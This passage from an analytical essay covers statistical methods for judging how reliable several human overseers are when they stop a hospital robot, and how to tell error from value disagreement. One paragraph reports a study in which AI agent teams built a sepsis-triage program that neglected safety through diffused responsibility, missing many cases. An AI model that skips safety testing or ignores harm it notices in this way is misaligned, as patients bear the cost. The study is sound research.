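In step 2, the timing of a stop matters as well as the stop itself. Suppose the robot crosses a floor that has a 10% chance of being slippery. Ada's and Cleo's hazards are 0.5 and 0.3 if it is, and 0.01 each if it isn't. A press by Ada alone in the first second is 35 times as likely if the floor is slippery, so it raises the chance of danger to 80%. If both are silent for three seconds and only Ada presses in the fourth, the ratio is 1.6 and the chance is 15%, because one of them would probably have pressed sooner if the floor had been slippery from the start. The danger may also have begun just before Ada's press, so a complete program would have to consider different starting times.

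The pull towards the group in step 3 can take the form of imaginary experience:

hazard = (presses + m × group hazard) / (seconds of danger watched + m)

With m = 20 and a group hazard of 0.4, a relief overseer who stayed silent through four dangerous seconds gets an estimated hazard of 8/24 = 0.33 instead of zero. Cleo has 1,540 seconds on record, so Cleo's estimate stays at 0.30. The pull toward the group hazard matters more as the robot improves, because stops become rare once it avoids most dangers.

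The full loop is a synthesis of several parts. Researchers have tested most of them, but separately, and usually with one overseer at a time or with ordinary labels.

| Part of the loop | Closest test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring danger from several people | Dawid-Skene and its successors, on labelled items | Presses that prevent other people's presses |
| Treating the others as censored | Standard practice in survival analysis | Overseers with a stop button |
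| Predicting when a person steps in | Korkmaz and Bıyık, with ten people supervising a robot arm one at a time | Separate skill, caution and vigilance for each of several overseers |
| Pulling estimates towards a shared starting belief | Simpson and Gurevych, on text labels | Stops |
| Learning a constraint function from stops | Poletti and colleagues, with one simulated teacher | Several human overseers |
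| Repeating all the steps together | None of these studies | The whole procedure |

Simulation would be the easiest first test, but if the simulated overseers follow the loop's own formulas, success would show only that the calculation works. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted their simulated supervisors to real interventions before using them to compare learning methods. A test of the loop would similarly need simulated overseers fitted to real stops.

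### Why the log can't show whether overseers are independent

The likelihood multiplies the overseers' chances together, so it assumes, like the Dawid-Skene model, that they react independently. In practice they may share a blocked camera, get tired at the same hour or distract each other by talking.

A longer log of first stops won't settle the matter. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) considers animals exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which it would kill the animal if there were no other causes. Researchers see only the shortest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis proved that for any pattern of ages and causes of death, there is a set of independent survival times that produces the same pattern, and that infinitely many joint distributions fit the same data.

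The proof constructs the independent set by calculating, at each age, the rate of death from each cause among the animals still alive, and treating that rate as the hazard of an independent process. These hazards reproduce the data no matter how strongly the real causes depended on one another. Dividing Cleo's presses by her time on watch is the same calculation, so a good fit to the log is no evidence that she and Ada are independent.

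The error can be large. In Tsiatis's numerical example, 61% of animals would live to age 5 if only the first cause existed, but the usual calculation gives 17% under the stronger of the two dependences he tries. A hospital that used logs from joint shifts to decide whether Cleo could work alone might be just as wrong.

Ties provide a partial check on independence. Tsiatis treated time as continuous, but a log in whole seconds can record two people pressing in the same second. Alghamdi corrects and extends a test for such data that Martin Crowder published in 1997. If Ada and Cleo were independent, then in the 1,540 seconds with the trailing cable, both would press in 231 seconds, only Ada in 538, only Cleo in 231 and neither in 538. Multiplying the first count by the last and dividing by the product of the other two gives 1. A ratio clearly above or below 1 rules out independence in equally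 dangerous situations, but a ratio of 1 shows only that some independent model would fit.

The check requires that the system keep accepting presses for the rest of the second, and that the people pressing haven't just seen the robot halt. It also fails when one of the four combinations never occurs, which Alghamdi handles by adding 0.5 to the counts of stops. If the log mixes mild dangers with severe ones, the ratio will exceed 1 even for independent overseers, because both press quickly when the danger is severe.

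Factors that affect the overseers differently can also help. In *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), Heckman and Honoré proved that such factors can make the joint distribution recoverable if they vary widely enough and act on the hazards simply enough. For example, extra duties might slow Ada but not Cleo. As Ada's hazard falls towards zero, she cuts off fewer of Cleo's reactions, until Cleo is effectively the only overseer. But the proof assumes that the link between their stopping times stays the same as Ada's duties change, which is doubtful when Cleo knows how busy Ada is.

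The assumption that overseers react independently matters most when nobody presses stop. If Ada and Cleo react independently to the trailing cable, the chance that neither presses is 0.04 over three seconds and 0.00003 over ten. If there is also a 5% chance that something blocks both their views for the whole event, those chances rise to 0.09 and 0.05. Silence of any length can then lower the odds of danger only about twentyfold. A designer can easily add that 5% to the model, but must estimate it from something other than first stops.

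### Watching less in company

Overseers with separate cameras may still affect one another, because each knows that the others are watching. Psychologists call putting less effort into a shared task than into one's own *social loafing*. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for this effect in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. While doing two other tasks, 36 participants supervised an automated system and could check its diagnoses against the raw data. Some worked alone, while others shared the supervision with a partner behind a partition and knew that only the team's result would count.

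People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Over the 48 minutes, checking rose slightly among people working alone and fell slightly among those with a partner. Each pair covered 125 diagnoses between them, which wasn't significantly more than one person alone. Two people checking independently, each as often as someone working alone, would have covered about 137.

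The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured only how often people checked it. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) also measured how many failures people found. People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the team did no better than one person. When people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and two of them together did better than one person.

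If working alongside each other reduced Ada's and Cleo's hazards by the same 25%, they would fall to 0.375 and 0.225. Together they would stop the trailing cable with a chance of 0.52 per second instead of 0.65, only 0.02 more than Ada alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, crews of two or three are more reliable than one person, but reliability falls as the crew grows further and eventually drops below that of a single operator.

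AI monitors may not solve this problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to choose between a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

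The researchers attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice harm, or to try to fix harm they noticed. Across all the models, the estimated gap shrank from 24 points to 4 after the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. On a second task, recommending news articles, the behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

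Each coder had a separate module to finish, so these teams are more like overseers who each watch one corridor than like four people watching the same robot. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did having them review one another's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part, worked better, and combining this with a written statement of the safety requirements worked best.

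The estimation loop can allow for these effects by letting an overseer's vigilance depend on who else is on duty, but estimating that dependence requires data that an ordinary log doesn't contain.

### Four ways to collect better data

| Design | What it identifies | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to shifts | How an overseer's hazard changes with company and working conditions | Slow when dangers are rare, and nobody backs up a solo overseer |
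| Private presses recorded without effect | Every overseer's presses up to the moment the robot halts | Extra staff, and some correct presses protect nobody |
| Replay to a second overseer | How someone who was absent would have reacted up to the stop | Viewing time, with less at stake for the viewer |
| Planted tests | Reactions to a known danger, including dangers that everyone misses | Many tests per person, which must look real |

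Random rosters let the program separate people's traits from the effects of their circumstances. If Cleo always works nights with Ben, the program can't distinguish her traits from the effects of the hour or his company. On solo shifts, nobody else can end the run before she reacts. But she may watch differently with a partner, so the hospital also needs shifts on which she has one. Detecting a fall in her hazard from 0.30 to 0.225 would require about a hundred of her presses in each arrangement, which could take years.

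To keep presses private, the hospital gives one overseer a working button and the others buttons that only record, and nobody sees anyone else's press. Biologists use a similar method to count animals. In *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals*, two observers on the same side of an aeroplane counted elephant herds with an opaque cloth hanging between them. The researchers could estimate how often observers missed a herd from the number of herds seen by only the front observer, only the rear observer, or both.

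Suppose Ada and Cleo both press at 96 dangers, only Ada at 64 and only Cleo at 24. Cleo caught 96 of the 160 that Ada caught, or 60%, and Ada caught 96 of Cleo's 120, or 80%. If their detections are independent, there were 160 × 120/96 = 200 dangers, and both missed 16. But if another 50 dangers happened behind a trolley that blocked both views, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 200. *Double-observer approach with camera traps can correct imperfect detection* warns of this error for pairs of wildlife cameras, where correlated detections make the cameras seem more reliable than they are and the animals seem fewer. *A Unimodal Model for Double Observer Distance Sampling Surveys* explains that the records of who saw what can't correct the error, because they don't show how dependent the detections are. The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms, but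 some of the presses by only one overseer will be false alarms.

Private presses also raise an ethical problem. Overseers who know that their buttons do nothing have less reason to pay attention, while one who doesn't know may see an injury coming, press in time and fail to prevent it. The method therefore best suits simulated runs, or robots with an automatic brake.

Replay is safer. The hospital shows Cleo a recording of a run that Ada stopped, without telling her about the stop. The recording can show whether Cleo would have pressed stop earlier than Ada, but not what Cleo would have done later, because the robot had halted. The hospital should mix in uneventful clips of the same lengths so that a sudden ending doesn't reveal the stop.

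A quicker method is to tell Cleo what Ada caught and ask her to look for anything else. In *The importance of evaluating standard monitoring methods*, a survey of moose droppings, a second observer recorded what the first pointed out and searched for anything the first had missed. The two swapped roles on each plot, and the method took less time in the field than two independent counts. However, people overseeing a robot may make less effort if they know about an earlier check. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people inspect boards for defects, either alone or in a team with a robot. On five occasions that the researchers compared, people teamed with the robot found an average of 3.3 defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

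Planted tests are the only one of the four designs in which the hospital knows the right answer. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million fictitious weapons that a European airport had shown to 728 baggage screeners over four years. As long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when the result has consequences for the person. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390. Twenty tests were enough to tell Cleo from the lenient overseer only because the two differ so much in severe cases.

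The screeners' scores also predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But the airport's system recorded only hits and misses, not false alarms. Screeners in an earlier study also thought that about a third of such images had visible flaws and looked unrealistic.

Planted tests can also provide the joint data that Tsiatis showed first stops lack. The hospital plays the same recorded danger on Ada's and Cleo's screens, and each recording continues until that person presses stop, so one person's press doesn't hide the other's reaction. If Ada misses 20 of 100 tests and Cleo misses 40, independent overseers would have about 8 misses in common. If they have 18 in common, the loop should treat silence from both as much weaker evidence of safety than it would for independent overseers.

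A recording appears on the screen even when a trolley is blocking the real camera, so these tests measure shared lapses of attention but not shared blind spots. To find shared blind spots, someone has to stage a harmless imitation of the danger in the corridor, as the airport's covert testers do at the checkpoint.

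## Telling error and unclear rules from disagreement about danger

Planted tests can measure an overseer's misses only because the hospital picks dangers that nobody disputes, such as a robot rolling towards a stairwell. There is no agreed answer on whether to stop a robot passing half a metre from a sleeping patient. If Dev stops it and the other three overseers don't, the hospital first has to find out why they disagree.

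*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why people disagree when they label chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. An *operational failure* means someone misunderstood the task or carried it out badly, as when Cleo misses a wet floor because she is on the phone. *Policy ambiguity* means the rule leaves room for interpretation. For example, "Stop the robot if it may harm a patient" doesn't settle whether waking a patient counts as harm. *Value pluralism* means people hold different views of what counts as harm. Overseers have a *value disagreement* if they would still differ over what counts as dangerous if all of them were skilled, attentive and fully informed.

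Training helps with disagreement caused by operational failures, and better wording helps with ambiguity, but neither resolves a difference in values. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They add another cause of disagreement, which they call impossibility, where the data don't contain the answer. If the camera can't show whether a patient is asleep, rewording the rule won't help. They also describe managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale probably meant that the task was unclear or impossible.

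The boundary between an unclear rule and a difference in values is blurry, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side. If a hospital adds "waking a patient is not harm" to its rule, it makes the rule clearer but also decides against Dev.

### The parts of a judgement about danger

A dispute about danger can be about how likely harm is, how bad it would be, who would bear it or how much risk is acceptable. Evidence can settle some of these questions better than others.

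| Part | The question at the bedside | What evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How often does a close pass wake or frighten a patient? | Nearly all of it, by counting |
| Severity | How bad is it to be woken or frightened? | The effects on sleep and recovery, but not how they compare with a late delivery |
| Who bears it | Does it matter that the patient can't move away and never agreed to the risk? | Who is exposed, but not how much their exposure should count |
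| Acceptable risk | How many frightened patients are too many for a minute saved? | What a stricter limit would cost, but not where to set it |

People may not keep these parts separate when they judge. In Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), *Just a strange pic*, 637 people rated how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful they thought others would find them. They consistently gave the second rating a higher score, by an amount that varied between demographic groups. This difference would not have shown up with a single question about harm. But the second rating is a guess about other people's reactions, so it mixes a factual belief with a concern for whoever is affected. An overseer who stops the robot "because patients hate it" may be mixing the two in the same way, and the hospital can check the factual part by asking patients.

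### How a reliability model misjudges Dev

Suppose the hospital shows the same 100 recorded clips to each of the four overseers separately. The clips are clear-cut enough that Ben's caution and Cleo's lapses don't affect their answers. All four agree that 20 clips are dangerous and 60 are safe. In the remaining 20, the robot passes close to a bed, and only Dev calls those dangerous.

A reliability model such as Dawid-Skene will side with the majority and treat the 20 bedside clips as safe. That makes 80 safe clips, of which Dev stopped 20, so his false-alarm rate is 25%. Everyone caught all 20 of the agreed dangers, but 20 out of 20 doesn't prove perfection, so suppose the model assumes that each overseer misses 5% of dangers. The prior odds of danger are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dev's stop multiplies them by 0.95/0.25 = 3.8. The other three almost never stop a safe clip, so each one's silence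 multiplies the odds by about 0.05:

odds of danger near a bed = 0.25 × 3.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0001

The model assigns a very high probability to Dev being wrong, although he is perfectly consistent, and more clips of the same kind would not change this. The probability is so high partly because the model counts one opinion three times, since Ada, Ben and Cleo are all silent because they don't consider a woken patient a danger. Counting their shared view once would raise the odds that Dev is right 400-fold, to about 0.05, but the model would still classify his stop as a probable mistake.

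The damage also affects stops away from the bedside. Suppose Dev is alone on duty and stops the robot near a stairwell, again with prior odds of 0.25. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, his stop raises the chance of danger to only 49%, while the same stop from Ada, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would raise it to 96%. Yet all of Dev's apparent false alarms happened beside a bed, and even those stops may have been justified.

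*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) reports the same problem in simulations. The simulations had 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, who labelled 500 items with five answers per item. On some items the two groups held opposite opinions. As the share of such items grew, Dawid-Skene and similar models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions but remained accurate for the majority.

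Their own model, NUTMEG, lets each group have its own true label for every item. It recovered most of both groups' opinions, and its estimates of individual annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model with one true label per item. But it must be given each annotator's group, and each group needs enough members. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five answers per item gave 92% accuracy on its opinions. When it made up 10%, accuracy was lower even with 15 answers per item. Dev is a group of one, so a model that gave him his own true labels could accept all his stops as correct, including those he made by mistake.

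### Why the same stops fit an error and a value

Random error can't explain Dev's record. If he raised false alarms on a random quarter of the safe clips, the chance that they would fall on exactly the 20 bedside clips would be about 3 in 10¹⁹. Dawid-Skene misses this pattern because it doesn't use the clips' content. However, a stable mistake about beds would explain the record as well as a difference in values would. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists unclear instructions and annotators' stable biases among the causes of systematic disagreement, so consistency alone doesn't show that a person's values differ.

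A simple model of one overseer's decision makes the problem exact. Suppose an overseer stops the robot when

w × p × s > T

where p is the chance of harm, s its severity, w the weight the overseer gives to whoever would bear it, and T the most risk they accept. Say that Ada has p = 0.1, s = 5, w = 1 and T = 1 for a close pass by a bed. The product is 0.5, so she lets the robot go on. Dev would stop it if he thought that harm was three times as likely, since 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. He would also stop it if he agreed with Ada about the likelihood but considered the harm three times as bad, or gave three times the weight to someone who can't move away. In all three cases the product is 1.5 and the log is the same.

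If Dev's limit T were a third of Ada's everywhere, he would also stop the robot at mild dangers in corridors, as Ben does, and those stops would be in the log. If he applied a lower limit only to sleeping patients, we could not tell this from the other explanations by looking at his stops. We can therefore infer from stops how the whole product compares with the limit, but not which part differs. Evidence could correct Dev if he overestimates p, but there may be nothing to correct if he has a higher w.

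Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the same ambiguity for labels in general. They divide errors into those caused by a difficult item, by an annotator's lasting tendencies, and by passing conditions such as fatigue. Dev's lasting tendency to stop near beds is an error if there is one truth for everybody, but it may be part of his own truth if each annotator can have one. Chew and colleagues offer a way to assess which assumption better suits a labelling task as a whole. But overseers could share one truth about stairwells and still have several about bedsides, so the hospital would need to assess each kind of situation separately.

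### Learning what each person objects to

Oesterling and colleagues try to infer annotators' rules from their labels alone. To build an *annotator policy model*, a program first marks which concepts from a list appear in each text. The main experiments use 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", which describe a text's content without judging whether it is harmful. The program then fits a simple model to one annotator's labels. One version adds up the weights of the concepts present and labels the text unsafe if the total is high enough. Another uses rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present" and labels the text unsafe if any rule is met.

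Both versions treat a text as safe by default. No concept can count in favour of safety, because people call a text unsafe for what it contains, not because it lacks some harmless topic. This one-sided approach suits stops, which also indicate only danger. From Dev's record, such a model could learn "unsafe if the robot is within half a metre of a bed and the bed is occupied". But some things make a situation safer, such as a nurse walking beside the robot. A one-sided model can represent this only if the designer thinks to include "no nurse nearby" as a feature.

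To test whether the method could recover known rules, the researchers instructed the language model GPT-4o to play two annotators. "Alice" treated content about weapons as safe, and "Bob" treated content about drugs as safe. Alice's learned model did not rely on features related to weapons, and Bob's did not rely on features related to drugs. The features that only Alice's model used all concerned drugs, and those that only Bob's used all concerned weapons. This was an easy case because the differences between the annotators were large and the list of concepts already covered them. When five language models labelled one data set without such instructions, the models learned from their labels matched between 71% and 83% of those labels, leaving 17% to 29% unexplained.

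The researchers then analysed 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety, 43,050 ratings in all. They compared each person's learned rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels. Some people marked conversations as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely. The instructions asked only about the chatbot's answer, so this was an operational failure. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers classed both as policy ambiguity, because the policy didn't clearly cover them.

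The learned rules did not come sorted into these categories. The researchers could tell that the first pattern was a mistake only because they could compare it with the written instructions. Someone who objects to a change of subject might have read an unclear policy differently, or might believe that a chatbot has a duty to contradict harmful claims whatever the policy requires. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree on but not why.

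They also learned rules from each demographic group's own majority labels and compared them with rules learned from the overall majority's labels, to see what majority voting had erased. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A program trained on the overall majority's labels would never learn such objections. The extra rules explained fewer of the disagreements for women, white people, graduates and the youngest raters, because these were the largest groups in their categories and had already shaped the overall majority.

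Group membership is still a poor guide to one person's values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight data sets of safety ratings from several countries. The estimate was that about 10% of items would be rated safe if raters from the cultures that consider them unsafe were left out. Yet a rater's cultural background accounted for only about 5% of the lasting differences between raters, and age, gender and ethnicity together also accounted for about 5%. The hospital therefore can't work out from Dev's background whether his bedside stops reflect his values.

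### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Expert judges also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. Four language models wrote 90 responses each, and the raters didn't know which model had written which. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. The researchers then interviewed them.

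Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that a common guideline sets as the upper limit for poor agreement. Raters disagreed most about responses to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, where a typical rating differed from the average by about 0.6 points, and least about responses to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, where the difference was 0.46.

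The experts agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was −0.203. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of responses a score of 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. A rater who gives nearly everything the same low score can produce a negative alpha, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that the experts ranked the responses in opposite orders.

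The interviews showed why the scores differed. Expert C gave high scores only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A required only that the chatbot suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold different values about the role of AI in mental health care, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds.

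That is plausible, but the rubric may also have been unclear. If it had said whether a high score requires an explicit reminder, the two experts' scores might have been closer, even if they still disagreed about whether chatbots should have to give one. Missing information also contributed to the disagreement. Expert B pointed out that the same response could help one patient and harm another, and that each rater had to imagine who was receiving it. Two psychiatrists with the same values could give different scores because they pictured different patients.

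Asking the hospital's overseers to score likelihood and severity separately would not be enough either. The psychiatrists had a scale for each, but their two scores correlated at 0.914, which suggests that they formed one overall impression of risk and reported it twice.

### Tests for a live system

The hospital can't tell from stops alone which explanation is right, so it has to change something and see whether the overseer's answer changes. The table gives the expected result for each cause.

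| Test | A slip | An unclear rule | A mistaken belief | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the case | The answer often changes | It may change or stay the same | It stays the same | It stays the same |
| Add information | Little effect | Little effect | The answer changes | It stays the same |
| Clarify the rule | Little effect | Overseers converge | It stays the same | Overseers may comply but still object |
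| Check which features the stops follow | No clear pattern | A pattern | A pattern | A pattern |

Suppose Dev sees five of the bedside clips again two weeks later, mixed with others, and stops all five. Someone who raised false alarms at random on 25% of safe clips would stop all five about once in a thousand times. Five repeats are therefore enough to rule out random slips, but not a lasting mistake.

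A changed answer is harder to interpret. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. They changed their answers about a quarter of the time, even on grammatical questions that supposedly have right answers. The researchers chose texts that had divided earlier annotators, so the figure may be lower for ordinary cases. But the study shows that people can be inconsistent about borderline cases without being careless. Dev might sincerely object to close passes and still waver when the robot is slightly further from the bed.

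Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that people who disagree with one another but not with themselves are probably expressing different perspectives, while people who also disagree with themselves are facing an ambiguous or difficult case. To test this, they asked two specialists to label each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement, and the specialists often disagreed about them. The experiment therefore didn't validate the theory, and a hospital shouldn't treat consistency as a measure of values.

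If the interval between repeats is too short, people may answer from memory, and if it is too long, their views may have changed. Harvey and colleagues report that there is no agreed standard. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a substantial delay and reversed the order of the two texts that people compared. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. That is good stability for a rating, but one point could be the difference between stopping a robot and letting it continue. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeats can also add errors, because the extra work makes people tired and careless.

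Repeats are even less informative for AI monitors, because a monitor may give the same answer on every run but a different one when the question's format changes. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) therefore measures stability across runs separately from stability across task designs. A hospital should vary the question's wording and layout before concluding that a monitor's answer is stable.

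The hospital could record what happens on 1,000 close passes and show each overseer the results. If 20 patients woke and none was hurt, Dev may stop objecting if he had believed that one patient in five wakes. If all four overseers accept the 2% figure and Dev still stops the robot, they no longer disagree about how likely a patient is to wake.

Sharing reasons can work well when there is a right answer. In *Cicero* (2018), online workers argued with one another over several turns, and their accuracy on a word-association task rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. When there is no right answer, discussion can mislead because people may give in to the group. Jafari and colleagues warn that if their psychiatrists had talked for longer, the study might have measured conformity instead of independent judgement. Dev would be arguing against three colleagues, so the hospital should show him the figures privately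 and record his answer before any meeting. If his answer doesn't change, that still doesn't prove his values differ, since he may not trust the figures or may be worried about something they don't cover.

**Clarifying the rule.** If overseers disagree only because they read the same rule differently, they should agree once the hospital clarifies it. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a discussion process in which people write a guideline for similar future cases instead of deciding the current one. For example, the overseers might write that the robot must stay a metre away from sleeping patients unless a delivery is urgent.

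People who understand a rule the same way can still make different decisions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist applied the first one's written rules to 865 possible answers to medical questions and flagged more of them as risky than the first had. The two later confirmed that they had understood one of the rules the same way. If people can reliably tell whether they share an understanding, the two differed on that rule because they had different thresholds for flagging an answer.

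This test can fail because a new rule can hide a disagreement over values. If the hospital tells overseers to stop the robot only to prevent physical injury, Dev may comply and no longer stop the robot at the bedside. The log will then look as if the old rule had just been unclear. Overseers reviewing a disputed clip should therefore say both whether the robot broke the rule and whether the rule should forbid what it did.

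The hospital should also check whether overseers' differing answers could both be right. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026) reviewed their own disagreements about toxic comments. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective.

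Vote counts can't show such compatibility. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people in Malaysia accept more than one of three chatbot responses to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most raters accepted. Similarly, Ada, Ben and Cleo's silence shows at most that they accept a close pass, and they might accept a detour too.

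Records from ordinary runs can make it hard to tell which features lead an overseer to stop the robot, because features occur together. If most beds are in narrow rooms, Dev's stops near beds may be objections to tight spaces. The hospital can show him clips that differ in only one respect, such as an empty bed, a patient who is awake or a quieter robot. If he stops the robot only in clips where someone is asleep, the width of the room is not the reason.

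Oesterling and colleagues used a similar check. They edited texts to remove what their models identified as unsafe, then asked the AI annotators again. The new answers matched the models' predictions in most cases. Some edits only added a disclaimer and left the harmful content in place, so someone needs to inspect the altered clips before relying on the result.

Even when we identify the right features, we still don't know why the overseer cares about them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels for possible hate speech. Pairs who chose different labels highlighted about as many of the same words as pairs who agreed, and some of the disagreeing pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The annotators who disagreed had probably read the posts correctly but applied different thresholds to the same evidence. Their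 thresholds could differ because they had different values or because the line between "offensive" and "hateful" was unclear.

If Dev stops all five repeated clips, accepts that 2% of patients wake, agrees that the written rule doesn't cover waking, and lets the robot pass empty beds, then a difference in values is the best remaining explanation. It still isn't certain, because no test can establish that he is fully informed, and an afternoon spent talking to patients might change his mind. Ada, Ben and Cleo should take the same tests, because their agreement could reflect a shared mistake rather than shared values. They may be underestimating how a fright affects someone recovering from surgery.

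## Whether a stop counts as evidence, delegated judgement or a veto

If Dev stops the robot beside beds because his values differ from his colleagues', how much weight the hospital should give those stops depends on why it listens to overseers, and better statistics can't settle it. Developers adjust language models using annotators' judgements of the models' answers, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons for using those judgements. Annotators might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority, meaning a right to decide how the system behaves. Coyne doesn't discuss stop buttons, so applying this distinction to stops goes beyond the paper.

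Whether a stop counts as evidence, delegated judgement or a veto, the robot should halt as soon as anyone presses stop, because there is no time to ask why. The three models differ in what the learning program should do with the stop afterwards.

### Three roles for an overseer

Under extension, Ada stands in for the managers who set the robot's rules, and her job is to stop it when they would. If they watch the recording and disagree, they can overrule her and have the program ignore the stop. Coyne finds extension in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. The researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft minimum when choosing annotators.

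If a stop counts as evidence, Ada is reporting on something that doesn't depend on what the managers think, such as whether a floor is slippery. The more reliable she is, the more reason her stop gives them to believe that the robot was in danger. A stop can also be evidence of a fact about people, such as whether patients mind the robot passing their beds. An overseer can help establish that as a good judge of what patients mind, or as one of a representative sample of patients.

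If an overseer has authority, a stop gives the hospital a reason to act on it whether or not the overseer is right, as a court's ruling binds people who think it mistaken. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by being an annotator. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by the group's decisions.

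Applied to stops, the models call for different overseers, different checks and different ways of combining what they do.

| Role | Who should oversee | How to check them | How to combine their stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to decide as the managers would | Compare their stops with the managers' verdicts on the same recordings | Settle each case one way, treat disagreement as noise and let the managers overrule |
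| Evidence about a physical danger | People who are good at spotting it | Planted tests, and agreement between overseers | Weight each stop by the overseer's hit and false-alarm rates |
| Evidence about what patients mind | A representative sample of patients, or people who know their views | Check that the sample is representative, or compare overseers' guesses with a survey | Keep the share who object, not just the majority's answer |
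| Authority | A representative group that the hospital has agreed to obey | Check that they represent the people affected, not that they agree | Use a procedure that is fair to those people |

Dev's position depends heavily on which row applies. If he is there to extend the managers' judgement, his low agreement with them is a reason to retrain or replace him. If he is there to represent patients, removing him for disagreeing would undermine that purpose. Coyne calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat".

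Overseers also need to know which role they have. "Stop the robot if it is dangerous" could mean to stop it when hospital policy requires it, when someone is about to be hurt, or when the robot shouldn't be allowed to do what it is doing. Coyne warns that vague instructions lead annotators to answer different questions, and suggests that this partly explains why they often agree so little.

### The argument for correcting caution

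Reliability models belong to the evidence row, and they give little weight to stops from the cautious Ben. The case for correcting his caution runs as follows:

1. All the overseers share one standard of danger.
2. Ben stops the robot more often than that standard warrants.
3. Therefore his stops should count for less.

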